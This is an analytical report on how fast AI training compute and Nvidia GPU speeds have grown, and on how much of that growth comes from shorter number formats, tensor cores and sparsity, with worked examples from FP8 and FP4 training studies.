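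Lohn and Musser also compare GPT-3 with the trend line. It took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, less than a fifth of the 20,000 that the trend predicted. A line that passes through 20,000 in May 2020 and doubles every 3.4 months would have been at about 34 petaflop/s-days when AlphaGo Zero came out, and OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is about 50 times higher. AlexNet was also above the line, by a factor of 37. The largest runs therefore went from well above the trend to well below it. By the end of 2021, the line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, about 43 times the largest run of that year in Epoch AI's table.

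Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend had ended. The evidence from AlexNet to GPT-3 is enough to show this without AlphaGo Zero. The claim that growth had nearly stopped is much weaker, because it depends on the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's current estimate, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Google's translation system used the most compute of any system before 2018. From that system to GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months. Growth then sped up again. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, a doubling every 5.5 months.

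Lohn and Musser did not expect the fast trend to last either. They calculated that by June 2026 a training run on the trend line would cost more than US annual GDP, and that doubling compute per dollar every two years would delay this by only 11 months. They also pointed to limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. These were good reasons to doubt that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, but they were a poor guide to the trend that followed. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend less on simply using more compute, yet the largest known run grew 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

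### How much depends on the start date and the sample?

We can test this with Epoch AI's table of notable models. The table below shows the average yearly growth in training compute from a large run in each of four starting years to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It also shows the growth from the median notable model of each starting year to the median for 2025, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Start | Large run (FLOP) | Growth to Grok 4 | Median model (FLOP) | Growth to 2025 median |
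|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | RNN LM, 5.4 × 10^16 | 4.7× a year | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.3× a year |
| 2012 | AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.1× a year | 2.9 × 10^17 | 3.5× a year |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan, 3.8 × 10^20 | 4.2× a year | 7.0 × 10^18 | 3.8× a year |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.2× a year | 1.0 × 10^21 | 5.3× a year |

RNN LM was a language model from Johns Hopkins University, and AlphaGo Fan was the first version of DeepMind's Go program. Every large run except AlexNet is the biggest of its year in the table. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's network trained on YouTube images is slightly higher than AlexNet's, at 6.0 × 10^17. Starting from Google's network instead would give growth of 4.9× a year.

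For the largest runs, starting from 2012 gives the fastest growth, but not by much. Even so, the difference between 5.1× and 4.2× a year compounds to a factor of about 12 over 13 years. The medians vary more, partly because they are based on so few models: five in 2010, eight in 2012 and 11 in 2015.

The gap in compute between the largest training runs and typical ones has also widened. AlexNet used less than twice as much compute as the median notable model of 2012. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much as the median of 2020, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much as the median of 2025. After AlexNet, the compute of the largest run grew a billion-fold, while the median grew about 14 million-fold. A chart of record runs therefore overstates the growth for a typical notable model by a factor of about 75.

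A badly chosen starting model can distort the growth rate more than any of those in the table. Growth from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 was 2.9× a year using OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute and 5.8× using Epoch AI's. An unusually large run at the start of a period makes growth look slow, just as one at the end made it look fast in the 3.4-month figure. Starting from GPT-3 has a similar but smaller effect. GPT-3 used almost three times as much compute as any earlier language model in Epoch AI's table, which helps explain why growth measured from it is lower than the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for the five largest models since 2020.

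Fitting a line through many systems reduces the problem. Epoch AI's 2022 study found a doubling time of 5.6 months starting in 2010 and 5.7 months starting in 2012. Epoch AI also found highly similar results for frontier models whether it started in 2017, 2018 or 2019. A line fitted to only a few systems can still mislead. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits one to 12 frontier models from AlexNet to 2026 and gets 3.5× a year. The last model's training compute is three billion times the first's, which is 4.8× a year over 14 years, so the choice of the ten models in between lowered the rate by more than a quarter.

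Growth rates measured over short periods are even less reliable. *AI Sovereignty* reports that the median notable model's training compute grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. Neither number is much use for forecasting, yet the paper adopts the second as its growth rate because the first looks extreme. Growth over the two years averaged 8× a year. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

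The rules for what counts as notable have changed too. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model can now qualify just by costing more than a million dollars to train. AlexNet was trained on two $500 cards, so this rule can add large recent models but hardly any from AlexNet's time. That would make the trend for notable models steeper. It could partly explain why Epoch AI's later fit to 428 models since 2010 gives 4.7× a year, compared with 4.1× in the 2024 update, although the later data also cover another 16 months.

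An error in a single estimate affects the calculated growth rate less over a longer period. Epoch AI allows for a tenfold error in either direction in the estimates it labels "likely". If Grok 4's figure were off by up to that much, annual growth could be anywhere from 4.2× to 6.1× since AlexNet, and from 2.7× to 6.7× since GPT-3.

### What would the old trends have predicted?

A forecaster in May 2018 could have started from either of two training runs. By OpenAI's count, the largest known run was AlphaGo Zero, at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In Epoch AI's table, the largest at that time was ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image network trained with 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The next table projects compute from each run, using doubling times of 3.4 and 6 months, to the dates of Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (about 10^27 FLOP, September 2026).

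| Start in May 2018 | Doubling time | Prediction for Grok 4's date | Prediction for GPT-6 Astra's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | 6 × 10^30, 12,000 times too high | 1.1 × 10^32, 110,000 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6 months | 3 × 10^27, 6 times too high | 1.5 × 10^28, 15 times too high |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.4 months | 3.7 × 10^29, 750 times too high | 6.7 × 10^30, 6,700 times too high |
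| ResNeXt-101 | 6 months | 1.8 × 10^26, 2.7 times too low | 9.5 × 10^26, about right |

The 3.4-month trend misses by far more than any plausible error in the estimates, whichever starting point is used. The 6-month trend does well, but its very close match for GPT-6 Astra is partly luck, because the estimate for that model is so uncertain. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Epoch AI published the 6-month figure in 2022, when it already knew about GPT-3 and its successors. A forecaster in 2018 could not have used it.

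Epoch AI's 2024 update allows a fairer test, because both Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra came out after it. The update recommended expecting growth of 4× to 5× a year. The largest run it included was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest run in July 2025 would have used 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 falls inside this range.

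For September 2026, the same rule gives between 2.4 and 4.4 × 10^27, so GPT-6 Astra used between a quarter and half of the predicted compute. The compute of the largest known run only doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long, costly runs, which may explain the gap. Grok 4 may also have been unusually large for its date, since it had more training data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. There is only one new estimate, and it is unofficial, so it is too early to tell whether growth has slowed or the figure for GPT-6 Astra is wrong.

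## How much of the rise in chip speed comes from shorter number formats?

The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The dense peak speed of Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip from 2025, is about 50 times that on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose cores, about 1,600 times on 16-bit numbers with its tensor cores, and about 8,900 times on 4-bit numbers. The B300's 4-bit speed comes from an MIT study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), and its other speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware tables. So any estimate of how much faster chips have become depends on how much of the gain from shorter numbers it includes.

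### Why does a chip work faster on shorter numbers?

A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds up the partial products. Doubling the number of digits quadruples the partial products, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the length. With floating-point numbers, the chip multiplies only the significant digits and adds the exponents. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an FP16 number has 11, so an FP32 multiplication needs 576 partial products, about 4.8 times as many as the 121 for FP16.

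Real circuits come close to this ratio. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of conference slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists the area and energy that basic operations need. In an older manufacturing process, an FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres, 4.7 times as much as an FP16 multiplier, which takes up 1,640. An FP32 adder is about three times as large as an FP16 adder. Together, an FP16 multiplier and adder need a quarter of the area and a third of the energy of their FP32 equivalents.

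On specification sheets, though, speed usually only doubles when the number length halves, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Nvidia's H100, for example, reaches about 990 trillion dense operations per second in FP16 and 1,980 trillion in FP8. The likely reason is that a chip also has to store numbers and move them to the arithmetic units, and the resources this takes only halve when the number length halves. Reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules by Dally's figures, about 170 times as much energy as an FP32 multiplication.

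### What do tensor cores add?

Before a chip multiplies two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. This takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5. A general-purpose core that does one multiply-add per instruction therefore spends about 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic.

A tensor core does much more work per instruction. The first version, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added the result to a third matrix. The product has 16 entries, and each takes four multiply-adds, so one instruction covers 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the preparation still takes 30. The energy per operation changes as follows:

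general-purpose core: (30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.8 picojoules

tensor core: (30 + 110) ÷ 128 ≈ 1.1 picojoules

That is a 14-fold saving with no change in number length. Peak speed rose by a smaller factor. Epoch AI's data make it possible to separate the effect of tensor cores from that of shorter numbers. The table gives dense speeds in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | New in this generation | FP32, general-purpose cores | FP16, general-purpose cores | FP16, tensor cores | Best FP16 speed ÷ FP32 speed |
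|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | FP16 in hardware | 11 | 21 | none | 2 |
| V100 (2017) | tensor cores | 16 | 31 | 120 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | TF32, sparsity | 19 | 78 | 310 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 67 | 130 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 | 62 | not separate | 2,200 | 35 |

On the V100, halving the number length from FP32 to FP16 doubled the speed, and tensor cores multiplied it by another four. On the H100, tensor cores multiplied it by more than seven. A chart that switches from FP32 to FP16 in these years combines the gains from shorter numbers and tensor cores, and most of the jump comes from the tensor cores.

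The last column has also grown because Nvidia has focused on tensor cores. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 in FP32 on general-purpose cores, and the gaps in other formats are much larger. The B300's INT8 speed is 1.6 × 10^14 OP/s, less than a twenty-fifth of the B200's, and AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times faster than the B300 on 64-bit numbers. A trend measured in one fixed format can therefore be based on a format that the manufacturer has stopped improving.

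TF32, introduced in 2020, makes even "32-bit speed" ambiguous. Tensor cores accept 32-bit numbers in this mode but round them to 19 bits before multiplying. The A100 reaches 19 trillion FLOP/s in true FP32 and 156 trillion in TF32. A chart may list either figure as its 32-bit speed.

### What does sparsity assume?

Since the A100, tensor cores can skip zeros in a matrix where at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which is called a 2:4 pattern. Developers can create this pattern by setting the two weights closest to zero in each group of four to zero. For example, the weights 0.9, 0.01, −0.4 and 0.02 become 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. The chip then does two multiplications instead of four, but Nvidia counts all four in the chip's sparse speed.

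The rigid pattern is a compromise. In 2015, Dally and a colleague showed that most of the connections in a neural network can be removed without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a practical way to use this, as Dally (2026) recalled in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. This was hard because hardware works best on regular streams of numbers, and zeros in random places make the streams irregular. A network whose weights are nearly all nonzero, as in ordinary training, gains nothing from the feature.

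### Huang's law

Nvidia's best-known claim about chip speed combines all of these gains. IEEE Spectrum named it "Huang's law" after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, *Heeding Huang's Law*. In June 2024, Huang said "AI compute" had increased 1,000-fold in eight years (1,053-fold by his figures), from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell generation. But the P100 figure is for FP16 and the Blackwell figure is for FP4 with sparsity, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out.

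The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divided the ratio by four to adjust for the shorter number formats and got 263, which still includes a factor of two for sparsity. The table below removes the extra factors one at a time.

| Comparison of the P100 with the B200 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 with sparse FP4, as Huang presented it | 1,053× | 138% |
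| FP16 with dense FP4 | 526× | 119% |
| Dense, adjusted to equal number length | 132× | 84% |
| Dense, adjusted to equal number length, per die | 66× | 69% |
| FP32 on general-purpose cores in both chips | 6× | 24% |

The fourth row adjusts for the B200's second die. A die is a single piece of silicon, and manufacturing equipment limits how large it can be. The B200 joins two dies of the maximum size, and Nvidia sells the pair as one GPU. Dally said that the company had "cheated a little bit" here. Adjusting for the second die makes sense when comparing what a given amount of silicon can do, but not when comparing the speed a buyer gets from one GPU.

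The choice of chip versions also somewhat inflates the increase. The P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s is the speed of its slower version, and the faster one reached 21 trillion. The figure of 20,000 trillion FLOP/s matches the faster of the two B200 versions in Epoch AI's table. Comparing the faster P100 with the standard B200, both in dense FP16, gives a 105-fold increase, or 79 percent a year.

Even a 105-fold increase overstates the gain for work limited by memory speed. The P100 could read 732 gigabytes per second from its memory, and The Next Platform expected the first Blackwell chips to read 8,000, about 11 times as much. Because 4-bit numbers are a quarter as long as 16-bit ones, the number of values a chip can read per second rose about 44-fold.

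### How much did Nvidia itself credit to number formats?

Dally has twice broken down a longer version of this comparison by cause, in slides from 2023 and a lecture from 2026. Both start with the K20X of 2012, which ran at 3.9 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. The slides end with the H100 and the lecture with Blackwell. Dally gave no figure for instructions in the lecture, so the 13× below is 5,000 divided by the other factors.

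| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell | Doublings, K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more work, including tensor cores | 12.5× | about 13× | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| Second die | none | 2× | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× | 12.3 |

By this account, shorter formats caused about two-fifths of the doublings and were the largest single cause. Manufacturing, the source of most progress in the era of Moore's law, caused about an eighth.

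The share of the rise that comes from shorter number formats depends on how one measures their effect. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the length three times. If each halving doubles the speed, as it usually does on specification sheets, formats account for a factor of 8, or a quarter of the doublings. Dally credits them with a factor of 32 because the resources needed for multiplication grow with the square of the length. The energy figures in his slides support this at least as far as 8 bits. An FP32 multiply-add takes 4.6 picojoules, while an INT8 multiplication added to a 32-bit total takes 0.3, about a fifteenth as much. But the gains given in the lecture do not multiply to 32. A fourfold gain from each of the first two halvings and "almost" fourfold from the third would give nearly 64, so a total of 32 would mean that the step from 8 bits to 4 only doubled the speed.

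A reasonable estimate is therefore that shorter number formats alone account for between a quarter and two-fifths of Nvidia's headline growth. The lower figure is better for correcting a chart of peak speeds, because it matches how those speeds change with the format. Under Dally's accounting, more of the gain comes from formats and less from the rest of the chip's design.

The growth rate also depends on the starting date. A 5,000-fold increase over 12 years is 103 percent a year, and a 1,000-fold increase over ten years is about 100 percent. Huang's version grows at 138 percent a year, partly because it starts in 2016 and so leaves out the four years from the K20X to the P100, when speed rose only about fivefold.

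The 2023 chart is titled "Single-Chip Inference Performance". Inference can often use shorter number formats and sparser networks than training can, so a factor that is fair for running a finished model may be too high for comparing training runs.

### Can a single number correct for bit length?

The US government needed a measure that covers every format when it restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022. Its rules use Total Processing Performance:

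TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length

Since a multiply-add counts as two operations, TPP is the peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several formats, its highest TPP is used. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 in both FP16 (312 × 16) and INT8 (624 × 8), just above the 2022 threshold of 4,800.

For the two chips in Huang's comparison, the calculation is:

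P100: 19 × 16 = 304

B200: 10,000 × 4 = 40,000

The ratio is 132, the same as in the table above, because multiplying by the bit length is equivalent to dividing out the gain from shorter numbers.

Multiplying speed by bit length corrects for shorter formats only when halving the length exactly doubles the speed. On the B300, halving the length from 8 bits to 4 more than triples it. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the chip's dense speeds as 4,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, a ratio of 3.1. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 in FP8 but 56,000 in FP4. In INT8, which Nvidia largely dropped from this chip, it is about 1,300. The B300's official TPP is at least 40 percent higher than the B200's, although the B300 is no faster on 8-bit numbers.

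The choice of number format affects conclusions about policy. In December 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers abroad. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, using the B300's FP4 speed and the H200's 8-bit speed because the H200 has no FP4 mode. With 8-bit speeds for both chips, the ratio is 2.3.

The bit length can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's version of FP4 stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory but only 19 in the multiplier. The A100's TPP in this mode is 4,992 if we count 32 bits and about 2,960 if we count 19. TPP also counts one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations, though they may not be equally useful in training.

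### Why do careful studies disagree?

Researchers can also follow one format over time instead of converting between formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues did this with 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, fitting a steady growth rate to their dense peak speeds. They found that speed grew 62 percent a year for 16-bit operations and 51 percent for 32-bit operations, doubling every 1.43 and 1.67 years respectively. Including sparsity raises both rates by about ten percentage points. Their highest rate for the full set, 73 percent a year for sparse 16-bit operations, is far below the 138 percent of Huang's law.

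Epoch AI finds much slower growth, at 36 percent a year for 16-bit operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote an Epoch AI rate of 28 percent for 32-bit operations. Over ten years, growth of 62 percent a year makes chips about 125 times faster, while 36 percent makes them about 22 times faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that the studies include different chips. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices, including gaming cards, Google's TPUs and chips from AMD and several Chinese companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives rarely used devices too much weight, and that Nvidia's data-centre chips better represent what most AI developers use.

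The other reason is how the two sources treat tensor cores. Epoch AI puts them in a separate series from general-purpose cores, so the jump from the P100 to the V100 appears as a gap between two trend lines and doesn't make either line steeper. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of general-purpose cores until tensor cores arrive and that of tensor cores afterwards, so the same jump counts as growth in their data. They argue that this is justified because both kinds of core compete for space on the chip.

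A comparison of just two Nvidia data-centre chips suggests that the second reason matters more. According to Epoch AI, the K20X (November 2012) reached 3.9 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. The B300 (August 2025) reaches 80 trillion in FP32 on general-purpose cores and 2,500 trillion in FP16 on tensor cores.

| K20X (FP32) compared with | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| B300, FP32 on general-purpose cores | 21× | 27% |
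| B300, FP16 on tensor cores | 640× | 66% |

These rates are close to Epoch AI's 28 percent and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62 percent, although both rows use the same chips. A comparison of two chips can't replace a fitted trend, but it shows that a gap this large can arise even when the devices are the same.

The comparison also starts in FP32 and ends in FP16, as Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit series does. Before 2016, Nvidia's chips could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for those years. This is a reasonable choice for developers who need at least 16 bits of precision, because 32-bit arithmetic was then the fastest way to get it. But the trend then includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, even though it appears to hold number length constant. A single doubling of speed over 18 years adds about 4 percent a year, and somewhat more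 in a fitted line if it comes near the middle of the period.

The 32-bit trend has a similar problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, so their series switches in 2020 to numbers that the chip rounds to 19 bits. The A100 is eight times as fast with TF32 as with full 32-bit arithmetic. Their 51 percent is therefore a good estimate of how fast Nvidia's chips improved for a programmer who supplies 32-bit numbers and accepts the rounding, but it is too high for one who needs full 32-bit precision.

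Epoch AI doesn't fully separate general-purpose cores from tensor cores either. Its FP16 series for general-purpose cores lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, which is the B200's tensor-core speed. If Epoch AI included such entries when it fitted the trend, the true growth rate for general-purpose cores is lower than 36 percent a year. In an earlier report, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI studied 47 chips and found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. Epoch AI put growth in the "raw number of operations per second" at only about 20 percent a year when it launched its larger database.

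A trend that excludes tensor cores leaves out part of the improvement, which Epoch AI reports separately. On average, speed is about 6 times higher in TF32, 11 times higher in FP16 on tensor cores and 13 times higher in INT8 than in FP32 on general-purpose cores. Shorter formats and tensor cores together account for about half of the overall improvement since they were introduced. The B300 comparison above fits this estimate well, since its 640-fold increase is a 21-fold increase in FP32 speed multiplied by a 31-fold advantage from the shorter format and the tensor cores.

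Epoch AI incorrectly states that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32. The speeds in its table, 2 × 10^15 and 6.7 × 10^13, give a ratio of 30, and the 2023 report also gives 30. The figure of 59 appears to use the sparse INT8 speed.

The studies disagree mainly about what counts as a faster chip. The higher rate is more accurate for the hardware developers used for training, since large training runs moved to 16-bit formats and tensor cores. The lower rate is closer to the improvement in general-purpose arithmetic. Neither rate isolates the effect of shorter number formats, because the higher one also includes tensor cores and the lower one excludes both.

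### Can the gains continue?

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law mainly as a basis for forecasts. They call it implausible, on physical and functional grounds, that bit lengths can continue to fall. The small number of halvings left supports their view. Nvidia halved the length twice in the eight years of Huang's comparison, from 16 bits to 4. At the same pace, it would reach 2 bits in 2028 and 1 bit, the shortest possible length, in 2032. Those two steps would make chips at most four times faster, and only if networks still worked with such coarse numbers. Memory use would fall by less. With the scaling factors that Nvidia's FP4 uses, a 4-bit number takes up 4.5 bits and a 2-bit number would take up 2.5, so the first step would cut memory use by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

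Tensor cores have also removed most of the instruction overhead. Dally puts what remains at about 11 percent in current GPUs, so removing it would make them only about 12 percent more efficient. Formats and instructions, the two largest causes in Dally's breakdown, together contributed a gain of more than 400-fold, and both are now near their limits. Manufacturing improved efficiency only threefold in 12 years, or about 10 percent a year.

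Dally nevertheless expects Huang's law to continue, according to Merritt, and points to sparser networks, improved memory and communication circuits, and better ways of representing numbers. Some of these don't require fewer bits. For instance, a chip could store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In Dally's slides, an 8-bit addition takes about a seventh of the energy of an 8-bit multiplication. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can postpone most of that work until the end of a long sum. The worst rounding error for a 4-bit logarithmic number would be 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for 4-bit floating point. Dally concedes that logarithmic numbers have not caught on, because floating point is almost as good and far more familiar.

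The history of the field gives Dally some support. Nearly every step in the 5,000-fold increase was a gain that designers could make only once, but Nvidia kept finding new ones. The limit on bit length will end one source of growth, but it doesn't rule out others. With the B300, for example, Nvidia raised FP4 speed well above twice FP8 speed without shortening the numbers further. That option has limits too, since it takes resources away from other formats.

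Still, a forecast of 138 percent a year assumes that Nvidia will keep finding replacements for all these gains at the same rate indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own lower rates will last, because short-term measures such as lower precision and multiple dies contributed to them. A more cautious forecast could use the increase in dense FP16 speed from the V100 to the B300, which both have tensor cores. That increase is 20-fold in just over eight years, or 44 percent a year. Per die, it is tenfold, or 33 percent a year. The B300 also uses 1,100 watts, compared with the V100's 300, so speed per watt grew by only about 23 percent a year.

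## Is an operation on a new chip worth as much as one on an old chip?

The B300's peak speed on 4-bit numbers is about 8,900 times the 32-bit peak of AlexNet's graphics card. Someone training a network would gain that much only if a 4-bit operation improved the network as much as a 32-bit one, and if both chips delivered the same share of their peak. Neither condition quite holds. The error from assuming they do is small for 16-bit formats and large training runs, but it can be severe for 4-bit formats, small networks and running finished models.

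### How does a network train on short numbers?

Developers rarely train entirely in one short format. In mixed-precision training, the chip does the large matrix multiplications on short numbers and keeps longer numbers for the steps where rounding does the most harm. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), by researchers at Nvidia and Baidu, set out the usual three-part method for FP16.

The chip keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a new FP16 copy for each step. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to an FP16 weight of 1 changes nothing. A thousand such additions would move an FP32 weight from 1 to 1.1 but leave an FP16 weight at 1. In one speech-recognition network, updating the weights directly in FP16 reduced accuracy by a relative 80 percent.

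The chip also adds up the products in FP32, because rounding errors accumulate over a long sum.

Finally, the program rescales the gradients, which measure how the error changes with each weight. Many gradients are smaller than FP16's smallest positive value, about 6 × 10^-8, and would round to zero. The program therefore multiplies the error by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, then divides the gradients by 1,024 before it adjusts the weights. BF16, the other common 16-bit format, covers nearly the same range as FP32, so it usually doesn't need this step, but it rounds more coarsely than FP16.

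The researchers tested the recipe on AlexNet, which classified 56.8 percent of test images correctly after FP32 training and 56.9 percent after mixed-precision training. So for AlexNet, the network at the start of most charts, a 16-bit operation was worth as much as a 32-bit one.

### What happens at 8 bits?

Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so an eight-bit format has to trade range against precision. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed two formats. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and represents numbers up to 448. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits. It represents numbers up to 57,344, but has only four values from 1 up to 2, compared with eight in E4M3. They recommend E4M3 for weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) and E5M2 for gradients.

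Rescaling matters much more in FP8 than in FP16. The smallest step in E4M3 is about 0.002, so if the largest weight in a table is 0.014, every weight would round to one of eight sizes without scaling. Multiplying the weights by 32,000 before rounding raises the largest to 448 and brings most of the format's range into use. The chip divides the factor back out once per sum, which adds little work. One factor for the whole network is often not enough. In a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, putting extra values into FP8 with a single shared factor raised perplexity from 10.19 to 12.59, even when the factor was well chosen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

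Micikevicius and colleagues compared FP8 with 16-bit training on 23 networks for images, translation and text, without changing any other settings. They judged the results to be within the normal variation between runs, except for one image network, MobileNet v2, which lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. But FP8 did slightly worse in 21 of the 23 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries, so FP8 probably does make results worse, though only very slightly. Perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 percent higher with FP8 in each of the five GPT models, which ranged from 126 million to 175 billion parameters.

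Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much compute would offset this loss. Increasing model size eightfold, from 22 billion to 175 billion parameters, lowered 16-bit perplexity from 7.21 to 6.65. At that rate, making up for FP8's rounding would take about 12 percent more parameters. Perplexity fell faster between 5 billion and 22 billion parameters, and at that rate it would take only about 3 percent more. If all the models were trained on the same amount of text, an FP8 operation was worth about 89 to 97 percent of a 16-bit one. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because the largest model's perplexities were measured three-quarters of the way through training.

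These experiments only simulated FP8. The researchers rounded the inputs of each multiplication to FP8 values and then did the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, so they could not have found problems in real FP8 circuits.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters on Nvidia's H800, using FP8 for most of the large matrix multiplications. The H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits in their running totals, which could make a sum of 4,096 products wrong by nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the partial sums to the general-purpose cores after every 128 products and continued in FP32. It also used a separate scale for each small block of numbers. Attention, normalisation and the tables that turn words into numbers stayed in higher-precision formats.

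With these measures, the loss in FP8 training stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss in BF16 training on two test models, which had about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The loss is the error that training reduces, and for language models it is the logarithm of perplexity. The GPT results of Micikevicius and colleagues work out to a difference of 0.16 to 0.24 percent, so the simulation was about right, provided that engineers work around the circuits' weak points.

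### What happens at 4 bits?

The effect of lower precision on training is easier to see at 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most multiplications in its own 4-bit format. The loss was about 1 percent higher than in an FP8 run for most of training and about 1.5 percent higher near the end. The two models still scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 62.58 percent for the 4-bit model and 62.62 percent for the FP8 model.

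This relied more on longer number formats and extra processing. Roughly 15 percent of the layers that do the large multiplications stayed in BF16. Nvidia also mixed the values within each block before rounding, so that one very large value would not dominate the scale, and rounded gradients randomly. Random rounding turns 0.3 into 1 with 30 percent probability and into 0 otherwise, so the result is correct on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0.

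A smaller experiment in the same paper can be used to estimate how much a 4-bit operation is worth. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 and in MXFP4, an industry standard that shares each scale among more numbers. After a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. If removing each percentage point of loss takes 36 percent more training, closing NVFP4's remaining gap of 1.5 points would take about 60 percent more. A 4-bit operation would then be worth about 0.63 of a 16-bit one. This extrapolation is crude, but even at that ratio 4-bit training is attractive, because a B200's dense peak speed is about four times as high in FP4 as in FP16.

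The gap between NVFP4 and MXFP4 also shows that bit length alone doesn't determine what an operation is worth. The same is true of 8-bit formats. Micikevicius and colleagues converted trained 16-bit models to FP8 and INT8. BERT Base, an older language model, scored 88.2 on a question-answering test in 16 bits, 88.1 in FP8 and 76.9 in INT8. An H100 has the same peak speed in both 8-bit formats, and they count equally toward Total Processing Performance.

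### Is there a general exchange rate?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula that covers all bit lengths. They fitted it to more than 465 training runs and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. When weights, activations and the stored values used by attention all have the same length, it is approximately:

loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E

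N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Rounding has the same effect as reducing the number of parameters from N to N_eff. The bracket is cubed because each of the three kinds of number contributes one factor.

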